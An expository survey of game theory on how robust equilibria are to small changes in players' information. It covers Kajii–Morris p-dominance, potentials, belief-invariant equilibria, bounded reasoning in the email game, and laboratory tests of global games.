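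Investing is not robust when θ = 0.4, because in the elaboration above nobody invests. To show that staying out is robust, Kajii and Morris use *p-dominance*. A combination of actions is p-dominant, for a list of probabilities p = (p₁, p₂, …), if each player i's action is a best reply whenever she assigns probability at least pᵢ to all the others playing theirs. Staying out is p-dominant here with p₁ = p₂ = 0.4, while investing is p-dominant only if both probabilities are at least 0.6. Kajii and Morris prove that a p-dominant equilibrium is robust if the probabilities sum to less than 1, as they do here for staying out.

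In games with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, this condition selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, except when there is an exact tie, and no other equilibrium is robust. Global games select the same equilibrium, but they use one family of perturbations and leave it as the only equilibrium, whereas a robust equilibrium only has to be among the equilibria of every elaboration.

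### How far a doubt can spread

The proof depends on a bound that holds under any common prior. Let E be the event that all players have the original payoffs and know it, and let C be the event that E is common p-belief, with player i required to believe with probability pᵢ. In the working-paper version of the article, Kajii and Morris (1995) show that if the pᵢ sum to less than 1, then

P(C) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(E)) × (1 − min pᵢ) / (1 − Σ pᵢ).

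For two players, we can check the formula by following a doubt from one player to the other. Suppose that both have to believe with probability 0.4 and that E fails with probability 0.01. If E fails because Ann's payoffs are unusual, Ann knows it, so only Bob can be in doubt. A type of Bob falls short of 0.4 only if he puts more than 0.6 on cases where E fails. Each 0.6 of probability outside E can therefore disqualify at most 0.4 inside it, or two thirds as much. The newly disqualified cases can then put Ann in doubt about Bob, which disqualifies at most two thirds as much again. The total is at most

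0.01 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 0.03.

The formula gives the same answer, since (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.8) = 3. The next table applies it to an event with probability 0.99.

| Belief required of Ann | Belief required of Bob | Factor | P(C) is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.92 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 25.5 | 0.745 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no bound | 0 |

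Kajii and Morris show that the bound cannot be improved. If the required probabilities sum to 1 or more, an event can have any prior probability below 1 and still never be common p-belief.

In the investment game, if the players have the usual payoffs 99% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which both stay out at least 97% of the time. The types who have common p-belief of the usual payoffs stay out, because each is confident enough that the other will too.

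This also explains how staying out can be robust even though, by the structure theorem, there are nearby types who must invest. Under a common prior, those types are rare. A player must invest only if she is more than 60% sure that the other will, so in a chain of such types each case must be less than two thirds as likely as the one before it. If the chain starts from a 1% chance that investing is dominant, the cases in which someone must invest have a total probability of at most 3%.

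Without a common prior, the bound fails completely. In an example adapted from Kajii and Morris, a number lies between 1 and 2,000, and E is the event that it is above 2. Ann thinks odd numbers are nine times as likely as even ones, and Bob thinks the reverse. Both initially think E is 99.9% likely. Ann then learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains the number, and Bob learns which of {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, …, {2000} contains it. Whoever learns a pair is 90% sure of its lower number. If Bob learns {2, 3}, he therefore thinks E is only 10% likely. If Ann learns {3, 4}, she is 90% sure that Bob has learned {2, 3}. The same reasoning applies to each later pair up to {1999, 2000}, so E is never common p-belief for any p above 0.1.

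### Games with no robust equilibrium

Some games have no robust equilibrium, even when their only equilibrium is strict. In Kajii and Morris's example, Ann, Bob and Carol each choose heads, tails or a safe action with a guaranteed payoff of 1/4. Ann wants to choose a different side from Carol, Bob from Ann, and Carol from Bob. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 for differing from this target, −1 for matching and 0 if the target plays safe. In the only equilibrium, all three play safe.

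The elaboration again uses a random number with slowly falling probabilities, but each player now learns only a set of three neighbouring numbers that contains it. Heads is dominant for Carol when the number is 0 or 1, and tails is dominant for Bob when it is 0. If Ann learns {0, 1, 2}, she is at least 2/3 sure that Carol will play heads. She then plays tails, because its expected payoff is at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is more than the safe 1/4. If Bob learns {1, 2, 3}, he is at least 2/3 sure that Ann will play tails, so he plays heads. Carol then plays tails if she learns {2, 3, 4}, and the pattern continues without end.

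Nobody ever plays safe, however rare the initial cases are. As these cases become rarer, each player's expected payoff approaches 1/3, so everyone does better than in the equilibrium that has disappeared. Each choice gives an expected payoff at least 1/12 higher than the alternatives, so the example still holds after small changes to the payoffs, and allowing players to make small mistakes would not restore the safe equilibrium.

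The example needs many types with related signals. Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium is robust if the analyst fixes a maximum number of states in advance, or if the players' signals are independent. Fixing a maximum ensures robustness only when the chance ε of unusual payoffs is small compared with one divided by that maximum, because a finite version of the example works with more than 2/ε states. Independence seems too strong an assumption for most markets, because traders read the same news.

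A game has a robust equilibrium if it has only one *correlated equilibrium*. In a correlated equilibrium, a device privately recommends an action to each player, possibly correlating the recommendations, and nobody gains by disobeying. As ε falls to zero, the equilibria of ε-elaborations can approach only correlated equilibria, so if there is just one, they must approach it. But this result concerns behaviour averaged across states. In one elaboration of matching pennies, the players choose heads or tails with certainty in every state, although each of the four combinations occurs about a quarter of the time overall.

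### Potential functions

The p-dominance condition becomes harder to meet as the number of players grows. Suppose three people play the investment game and investing pays θ − 1 + l, where l is the proportion of the others who invest. With θ = 0.4, staying out is still p-dominant with p = 0.4 for each player, but the three values of p now sum to 1.2.

A *potential* can settle such cases. It is a single function of everyone's actions, and whenever one player switches actions, it changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In the three-player game it equals 0 if nobody invests, −0.6 if one player does, −0.7 if two do and −0.3 if all three do. *Incomplete Information Robustness* credits Ui (2001) and Pram (2019) with showing that an equilibrium is robust if it alone maximises the potential, though Ui used a slightly weaker definition of robustness. The potential in this game is highest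 when nobody invests, so that equilibrium is robust.

Many games have no potential. Morris and Ui (2005) introduced a *generalized potential*, which assigns values to sets of actions instead of single actions, and showed that it identifies robust equilibria in the same way. Oyama and Takahashi (2020) found a condition of this kind that is also necessary in games where each player has two actions and gains more from the higher one when others choose it. Outside exceptional cases, everyone's taking the higher action is robust if and only if the game has a *monotone potential*. This is a function that is largest when everyone takes the higher action and that, once we rescale each player's payoffs by a suitable positive factor, never rises by more than a player's payoff does when that player switches to the higher action.

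### Correlation that belief hierarchies do not record

If the players are uncertain about the payoffs even in the analyst's own model, equilibrium raises a problem that rationalizability avoids. *Incomplete Information Robustness* illustrates this with an example from Liu (2015). Two states are equally likely, and neither player has any further information about the state. Ann and Bob each choose α or β. Each gets 1 if their actions match in the first state or differ in the second, and 0 otherwise. Each player's expected payoff is therefore 1/2 whatever actions they choose.

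Now suppose that each player has a private coin. Both coins are fair, but they land on the same side in the first state and on opposite sides in the second. Ann learns nothing from her coin about the state or about Bob's coin, so her belief hierarchy stays the same. Yet if both play α on heads and β on tails, they always get 1, and this is an equilibrium.

Rationalizable actions do not change, because the definition already allows Ann to conjecture that Bob's action is correlated with the state. Other solution concepts depend on more than the hierarchy. Ely and Pęski showed in 2006 that, in two-player games, a version of rationalizability without such conjectures depends only on a richer hierarchy, which also includes what a player would believe if she learned the other's type. Liu showed that we can split any model into a correlating device and a model in which different types have different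 hierarchies. Like the coins, the device gives no single player any information.

An analyst who does not know whether such a device exists can choose a solution concept that allows for one. In a *belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium*, players receive private recommendations that may be correlated with the state. No player gains by disobeying a recommendation or learns anything new from it about the state or the other players' types. Liu's results imply that these equilibria produce exactly the same outcomes as ordinary equilibria across all possible devices.

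*Incomplete Information Robustness* shows that a small perturbation can produce this correlation without any coins, so ignoring it can be a serious mistake. A random number n again equals k with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ, and the players learn the same pairs of numbers as in the investment example. The state is the first if n is odd and the second if n is even and above 0. When n is 0, α is dominant for Ann, and Bob wants to differ from her. Bob therefore plays β if he learns {0, 1}, Ann plays β if she learns {1, 2}, Bob plays α if he learns {2, 3}, and so on. Ann and Bob end up matching whenever n is odd and differing whenever n is even and above 0, so they get 1 unless n is 0. This is the only equilibrium, whereas in any ordinary equilibrium of the original model each player expects 1/2.

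The paper's main theorem shows that in games with a generalized potential, the belief-invariant equilibria that maximise the expected potential form a robust set, meaning that every nearby information structure has a belief-invariant equilibrium close to one of them. In the coin example, the players share one payoff function, which also serves as the potential. Only the outcome with the coins achieves the maximum of 1, so that outcome is robust and no ordinary equilibrium is. Every game has a trivial generalized potential that puts all actions in one set, but with this potential the theorem shows only that the set of all belief-invariant equilibria is robust. An analyst therefore needs a more informative potential to learn more from the theorem.

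Ordinary equilibria are more likely to be robust when players want to choose higher actions when others do. If such a game has a potential and only one ordinary equilibrium maximises that potential, that equilibrium is robust. The paper applies this to a version of the investment game in which θ = rⁿ⁺¹, with r just below 1, and each player learns that n is one of two neighbouring numbers. Since θ always lies strictly between 0 and 1, no player has a dominant action, and always investing and never investing are both equilibria. In the robust equilibrium, players invest when θ is above a cutoff. With r = 0.99 and a probability of 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ for each n, the cutoff is about 1/2, as in a global game. The analyst's model does not need dominance regions, because the perturbations supply them.

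### When two information structures are close

An equilibrium is robust if it survives every unlikely perturbation. We can also look for perturbations that preserve every equilibrium. Monderer and Samet's 1989 theorem shows that a perturbation of a complete-information game does so if, with high prior probability, the payoffs are common p-belief for p close to 1.

In the 1990s, two papers extended this to models in which players are uncertain from the start. Kajii and Morris, in *Payoff Continuity in Incomplete Information Games* (1998), call two probability distributions over types strategically close if, in every game with bounded payoffs, any equilibrium under one is matched by an approximate equilibrium under the other with nearly the same payoffs. They prove that this requires the distributions to assign similar prior probabilities to all events. It must also be very likely that the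 players have approximate common knowledge that their beliefs under the two distributions are close. Monderer and Samet (1996) had reached a similar condition by fixing the prior and varying what each player can observe. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Kambhampati showed only in 2023 that the two results are equivalent.

Both papers let payoffs depend on the players' types in any way. Bergemann and colleagues instead fix a finite set of payoff states and describe types by their belief hierarchies. They use belief-invariant equilibria, partly because these always exist, whereas a model with uncountably many types may have no ordinary equilibrium. Two information structures are within ε of each other if, under each of them, with probability at least 1 − ε, the players have common (1 − ε)-belief that their hierarchies are within ε of hierarchies possible under both. Hierarchies only need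 to be close order by order, so approximate common knowledge has to control the higher orders. Their main theorem is that this is the least demanding notion of closeness that makes equilibrium outcomes continuous in every game.

As written in the 2024 paper, the distance depends only on which types are possible, not on how likely they are, which seems to be an oversight. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a public announcement reveals the true state with probability 1/2 in one structure and 1/5 in the other, and otherwise reveals nothing. The same types are possible in both structures, so the distance between them is zero. But someone who guesses the state will be right 75% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. Kajii and Morris rule this case out by requiring similar prior probabilities, and the theorem appears to need a similar condition.

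The proof that approximate common knowledge is necessary combines two games from earlier papers. Players report their beliefs up to some finite order, with payoffs that reward accuracy. They also choose between two other actions, one of which is dominant for anyone who reports beliefs that are impossible under the other structure. That action then spreads to other types, as the safe action does in the email game. Monderer and Samet, and Kajii and Morris, did not need the reports because they could give chosen types a dominant action directly.

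Correlation outside the hierarchies is also close to correlation inside them. If Ann's coin in the earlier example favoured heads very slightly in one state, heads and tails would give her different first-order beliefs, and the correlation would appear in the hierarchies. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when there are at least two payoff states, any belief-invariant equilibrium can be reproduced as an approximate ordinary equilibrium of some nearby finite structure. This is a good reason to allow for such correlation even when no correlating device is apparent, since tiny differences in players' beliefs about the state can have the same effect.

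### Players with opposed interests

Approximate common knowledge matters much less in zero-sum games. Suppose that payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and that Ann and Bob learn about two equally likely states, a and b, through the endless email exchange, with a loss rate of 10%. Ann knows the state, so she can secure at least as much as she could if it were publicly announced. Bob can follow his best strategy for the announced game by acting as if b had been announced when he receives any message, and a when he receives none. He is wrong only if the state is b and Ann's first message is lost, which has probability 0.05. Ann then gains at most 2, so the email exchange raises the value of the game to her by at most 0.1 compared with a public announcement. This difference disappears as the loss rate falls to zero.

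None of this depends on Ann's beliefs about Bob's beliefs, because Bob's strategy protects him whatever she thinks he knows. Correlation between signals does not matter either. *Value-based distance between the information structures* shows that if neither player's new signal is valuable on its own, adding both signals changes nothing.

*Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* gives an exact formula for this kind of comparison. The most that Ann can gain in any such game by moving from structure u to structure v equals the smallest total difference in probabilities that remains after we add noise to Ann's signals in u and to Bob's in v. For finite structures, this is a convex optimisation problem that a computer can solve.

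High-order beliefs can still matter in zero-sum games, although not near any structure with countably many types. The 2021 paper constructs an infinite sequence of information structures in which each player gets one more signal at every step. All structures from the nth onwards have the same first n orders of belief, but for any two structures in the sequence, there is a game whose value differs between them by at least a fixed amount. No finite set of structures can therefore approximate all the others. This result gave a negative answer to the last open problem of the three about repeated games that Jean-François Mertens posed in 1986.

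## Limited reasoning and laboratory evidence

All the fragility results assume that players can carry out any number of rounds of elimination and are commonly certain that everyone else will too. If real people stop after two or three rounds, or expect others to stop there, very high-order beliefs may matter much less than the theory implies. Several theorists have modelled such players, and economists have run related games in the laboratory.

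### Players with different depths of reasoning

In *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, Strzalecki (2014) gives each player a *level*. A level-0 player follows a fixed rule without thinking about the other player. Everyone else chooses a best reply to opponents they believe to be at lower levels. This framework covers both the *level-k* model, in which each player is sure that the other is exactly one level below, and the *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which players know the relative proportions of all the levels below theirs.

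Take the email game with a gain of 1 from success, a loss of 2 from failure and a loss rate of ε, and suppose that level-0 players always take the risky action. When ε is small, players at every higher level play safe as Ann₀ and Bob₀. Ann₁ assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to facing Bob₀. If she also thinks with probability x that Bob is at level 1 or above, and expects Bob₁ to take the risky action, then that action gives her an expected payoff of

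1 − 3x / (2 − ε).

She is willing to take it if x is at most (2 − ε)/3, or about 0.63 when ε is 0.1. The same calculation applies to later types. The elimination reaches the next type only if that player is sure enough that the other player's level is high enough for the elimination to have affected him.

Strzalecki's condition limits how much players' beliefs about the other player's level can rise with their own level. Every increasing sequence of levels must contain a level whose players assign a probability below (2 − ε)/3 to the other player being at or above the previous level in the sequence. He proves that, under this condition, there is a number n and an equilibrium in which players of every level take the risky action after n or more messages.

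For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5. A level-2 player thinks it 60% likely that the other player is at level 1, so she takes the risky action as Ann₁. A level-3 player thinks it 72% likely that the other player is at level 1 or 2, so she plays safe as Ann₁, and so do players at all higher levels. But only 19% of players are at level 3 or above, which is too few to deter Bob₁ from the risky action. So players of every level take the risky action from Bob₁ and Ann₂ onwards.

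The level-k model violates the condition. A level-100 player in Ann's role is sure that she faces a level-99 player and takes the risky action only if her screen shows more than 50. No single number of messages is enough for all levels. But for a fixed distribution of levels in the population, the proportion of players who take the risky action approaches 1 as the number of messages grows. The result for the general model still holds if fewer than a third of players reason without limit and those players know how many others do.

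These conclusions depend heavily on how level-0 players behave. If they always play safe, so does everyone else. If they choose at random with equal probabilities, as many applications assume, a level-1 player expects −0.5 from the risky action, so everyone above level 0 again plays safe. Strzalecki's result requires level-0 players to take the risky action more than two thirds of the time, or to start taking it after some number of messages. Equal probabilities would be enough if the gain from success were slightly larger than the loss. Limiting depth therefore replaces an assumption about very high-order beliefs with one about how people who do not reason strategically behave.

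### Losing count

*The E-Mail Game Revisited* (Dulleck, 2002) studies players who can reason without limit but sometimes lose count of the messages. Suppose that M = 2, L = 4 and ε = 0.1, and that Bob cannot tell whether his screen shows 5 or 6. Ann's screen must then show 5, 6 or 7. Bob assigns a probability of only 0.29 to Ann's screen showing 5, because it does so in just one of the four possible cases. If Ann plays safe at 5 and risky from 6 onwards, the risky action gives Bob an expected payoff of 0.71 × 2 − 0.29 × 4 ≈ 0.26, so he takes it. Ann₆ knows that Bob's screen shows 5 or 6, so she takes it too. Bob's inability to tell 5 from 6 therefore stops the elimination, and every later type also takes the risky action, including those who can read their screens perfectly.

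Cianciaruso and Germano (2011), in *Quotient Spaces of Boundedly Rational Types*, use a similar mechanism. In their model, players cannot tell apart two of their own types that have the same beliefs up to some order. For any number k, they find limits on the two players' orders that allow an equilibrium in which both take the risky action after k or more messages, if messages are lost rarely enough.

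In both models the result depends on which numbers a player confuses. Dulleck shows that the original paradox returns if both players count in units of the same odd size and the units overlap in a particular way. He also assumes that the players have common knowledge of which numbers Bob may confuse, or of how likely Bob is to confuse them. This assumption is at least as doubtful as the assumption that players have common knowledge of the payoffs.

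### Doubts about rationality

Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that the email game counts against the assumption that people have common belief in one another's rationality. By "rational" he means only that an action makes sense. A general who refused to attack after seventeen messages, for example, would struggle to explain himself to his queen. Lederman concludes that if attacking makes sense but is incompatible with common belief in rationality, we should give up the assumption of common belief.

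He shows how this works in a model with ε = 0.1, a gain of 1 and a loss of 2. One type of Ann is irrational and takes the risky action once she has sent one message, although she expects to lose 0.58. One type of Bob thinks there is a 60% chance that he faces this Ann. After sending one message, he expects a payoff of 0.37 from the risky action, so he is rational to take it. A rational type of Ann who thinks there is a 60% chance that she faces this Bob takes the risky action after two messages, for the same reason. With more types, the players can believe each other to be rational up to any finite order and still coordinate.

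Takamiya and Tanaka (2006), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*, show that rational players can coordinate in the risky state only if their mutual knowledge of the payoffs extends to a higher order than their mutual knowledge of rationality. For example, if rationality is mutual knowledge only up to the third order, the payoffs must be mutual knowledge up to at least the fourth. In some models, but not all, this condition is also sufficient.

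A critic could restore the paradox by stipulating that the generals commonly believe each other to be rational. Lederman replies that our intuition is about what it makes sense for people to do, not about people who satisfy that stipulation. This seems right, but his argument does not establish which assumption of common knowledge is at fault, as he acknowledges. The model also works only if the suspected irrationality favours the risky action. If the irrational type of Ann always played safe, doubts about her would make coordination harder. The model also does not make behaviour less sensitive to high-order beliefs, since coordination now depends on a possibly remote doubt about someone's rationality.

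### Multiplicity that survives small changes

*Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) drops the structure theorem's assumption that all players reason without limit. In its model, a player of depth k has beliefs only up to order k. A player of depth 1 has beliefs only about the payoffs, and she may expect the other player to do anything.

They illustrate their result with the investment game in which investing pays θ if the other player invests and θ − 1 otherwise, and θ is either 2 or −1. A depth-1 player who thinks the two values equally likely expects 0.5 from investing if the other player invests and −0.5 if he does not, so both actions are rationalizable for her. The same holds for any depth-1 player who assigns the higher value a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Both actions are also rationalizable for a depth-2 player who has similar beliefs about θ and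 expects to face such a depth-1 player, and so on for greater depths. They are rationalizable too for a player of unlimited depth who is certain that she faces one of these limited players, for a player who is certain of facing her, and so on.

Both actions also remain rationalizable for all types close to these. The chains behind the structure theorem end with a player who has a dominant action, but here the chain ends with a player who has no very high-order beliefs to change.

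The general theorem assumes a rich enough set of payoffs, which must allow some beliefs about payoffs under which several actions can each be the unique best reply. Then, for every finite m, there are players of unlimited depth who have mutual belief up to order m that everyone's depth is unlimited, and for whom all of those actions are rationalizable and remain so under small changes in beliefs. Heifetz and Kets also apply the idea to global games. For any signal strictly between 0 and 1, both investing and staying out are robustly rationalizable for such players once the noise is small enough, so the risk-dominant action is no longer the only prediction. For every m there are also models in which every strict equilibrium is robust, which leaves a role for refinements.

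The theorem guarantees that such types exist, but not that multiplicity is robust for every type. Its players' doubts are remote only in that they appear at a high order of belief. In the example, someone far along the chain is certain that the next player's depth is limited. The types are therefore close to standard ones only order by order, as in the structure theorem, and Weinstein and Yildiz's types with a single rationalizable action still exist. A modeller who knows finitely many orders of belief cannot tell which kind of type a player has. Heifetz and Kets also treat depth as something the modeller could detect. They never count a player who stops at order 5 as close to one who stops at order 6, even if their first five orders of belief are the same.

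The assumptions at the bottom of the chain also matter. Suppose all depth-1 players expected the other player to toss a coin. Each would then invest if she thought θ = 2 more likely than not, and stay out if she thought it less likely. Except in exact ties, each would have only one best action, so the chain of multiplicity could not start from these players.

### Speculative attacks in the laboratory

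*Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2002) reports the largest of the early experiments on global games. They ran 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, with 15 participants in each and 345 students in all. The game imitates an attack on a currency, although the instructions did not mention one. The safe action paid T, either 20 or 50. The risky action paid Y if enough of the 15 participants chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer participants had to choose the risky action for it to pay. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each participant saw a private signal within 10 of it. Participants made ten choices in each of 16 rounds, with feedback after every round.

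When everyone sees Y, both actions are rationalizable for values of Y from T up to more than 70. With private signals, the theory predicts a single cutoff. The table compares this cutoff with the average value of Y at which the risky action began to succeed.

| Safe payoff | People needed when Y = 40 | Predicted cutoff, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
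| 20 | 6 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 6 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

About 92% of inexperienced participants' choices in a round fitted some sensible cutoff. Cutoffs rose with the safe payoff and with the number of people needed, as the theory predicts. But when the safe payoff was 50, people took the risky action at much lower values than predicted, which made them better off.

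Although public information allows several equilibria, it did not make outcomes erratic. Cutoffs varied about as much between public sessions as between private ones, and within a session success was, if anything, slightly easier to predict with public information. The cutoff was about 2.5 points lower with public information, which made a successful attack about three percentage points more likely. The published article, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), describes the differences between the two kinds of information as small.

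These results support the theory's account of how cutoffs respond to payoffs, but they provide little evidence about whether participants reasoned as the theory assumes. Many participants wrote afterwards that they had chosen the risky action whenever the number exceeded the safe payoff by some margin, such as 10 or 20, which they adjusted with experience. Cutoffs also depended on the order of the two stages. When the safe payoff was 20, groups that had first played with a safe payoff of 50 used cutoffs about 5 points lower than groups that started at 20.

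Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, tested a smaller global game that can be solved by iterated elimination. According to Heinemann and colleagues, who describe an earlier version, behaviour converged to the predicted equilibrium whether information was private or public. But the predicted strategy in that game is also the most cautious one, so participants who just wanted to avoid risk would have come to play it too.

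In symmetric games with two actions, the global-game prediction is also the Laplacian action, the best reply when every level of participation seems equally likely. In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Heinemann (2024) used asymmetric games in which the two differ and found that the Laplacian action predicted individual choices better. This favours the view that people are unsure what others will do and respond sensibly to that uncertainty, without working through the elimination.

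People also seem to give public signals less weight than they should according to the theory. In another experiment, Heinemann and a co-author gave participants both public and private signals. Even when their only aim was to match one another, participants kept using their private signals, which prevented full coordination. The researchers calculate that, for players who reason only two steps ahead, more precise public signals always raise expected welfare, but more precise private signals can lower it when coordination is socially desirable.

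### Messages and shared knowledge

In 2003, Colin Camerer reported a direct test of the email game with a limited number of messages. According to Strzalecki, participants at first behaved much as Strzalecki's own model predicts. They were more likely to take the risky action the more messages they had exchanged, and nobody played safe after six or more. But over several repetitions with changing partners, the number of messages they required before taking the risky action rose until it exceeded the limit, and coordination broke down.

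Strzalecki suggests that participants may have revised their views of other people's levels, or that repeated play gave them more time to think. They may also have learned from losses. A player who takes the risky action at the lowest number of messages at which others do so will usually find that the other player has stayed safe, and may wait for one more message next time. If everyone does this, the threshold gradually rises, as it does in the elimination, without anyone thinking about high-order beliefs. Limited depth then predicts how people play an unfamiliar game better than how they play after long experience.

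Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, built a chain of beliefs without any messages. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, at times between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They can meet in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00, and otherwise they should go to their offices. Someone arriving at 8:50 may have a colleague arriving at 9:00, someone arriving at 8:40 may have a colleague arriving at 8:50, and so on. Meeting in the canteen cost slightly less than both going to their offices, while a mismatch could cost up to $9.21 of a $10 bonus. The 680 online participants played up to ten rounds, and 122 students played up to thirty without real payment.

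About half of the participants went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:50, about 90% did at 8:40, and nearly everyone did at earlier times. Online participants kept an average of $2.36 of their bonus. A pair who always went to their offices could have kept $9.80 each, but the online participants did not learn to do this. Participants were asked what arrival time would make the canteen safe if they could agree on one beforehand, and fewer than 4% answered that no such time existed. When asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00.

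The answers suggest that people treat a few levels of shared knowledge as if they were common knowledge. The choices are harder to interpret, because both players lose from a mismatch here, whereas in the email game only the player who takes the risky action loses. Suppose you arrive at 8:50 and expect a colleague who arrived at 8:40 to go to the canteen. If 8:40 and 9:00 are equally likely, you have an even chance of a mismatch wherever you go, and meeting in the canteen is slightly better than both going to your offices. Going to the canteen whenever you arrive before 9:00 is therefore an equilibrium, even though both players would do better by always going to their offices. Elimination does not rule it out, just as it does not rule out an attack when the generals share the losses. This may be why participants here kept going to the canteen, while Camerer's participants gave up on coordination.

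Other experiments compare private, shared and common knowledge by telling participants who knows what. Bolander and colleagues report that people consistently choose differently after a public announcement than after private messages. Kyle Thomas and colleagues (2014) ran one of these experiments, on collaboration in a market, and found that participants had trouble telling orders of shared knowledge apart. These experiments usually stop after two or three orders because sentences about higher orders become too convoluted to follow.

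### What choices can reveal about beliefs

Experimenters often fit a level to each participant, but someone who behaves like a level-2 player may be unable to think further, or may be able to but expect others to stop at level 1. In *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, Liu and Ziegler (2025) build a model that separates these two explanations, and conclude that experimenters can read the fitted levels as beliefs about opponents instead of as limits on ability. If the analyst does not know what level-0 players do, the core assumptions shared by level-k models allow every action that is a best reply to some belief about the other player. Even at high levels, they restrict behaviour no more than one round of elimination does.

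The structure theorem depends on beliefs that experiments are even less able to control. Experimenters change a signal or an announcement, which can affect many orders of belief at once. They do not change a participant's fiftieth-order belief while holding the first forty-nine fixed. They also cannot create common certainty by reading the rules aloud. Heinemann and colleagues gave their participants common information, which they distinguish from common knowledge. They doubt that people reach common knowledge, because earlier experiments found that people rarely reason more than three levels deep.

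People may not need to reason through every level of beliefs about beliefs to hold the kind of belief that supports coordination. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) uses the fixed-point definition of common p-belief, which avoids listing those levels one by one. Participants who all hear an announcement in the same room can respond to that shared event directly. Their choices can show whether they are confident enough to act on it, but not whether they hold a particular fiftieth-order belief.
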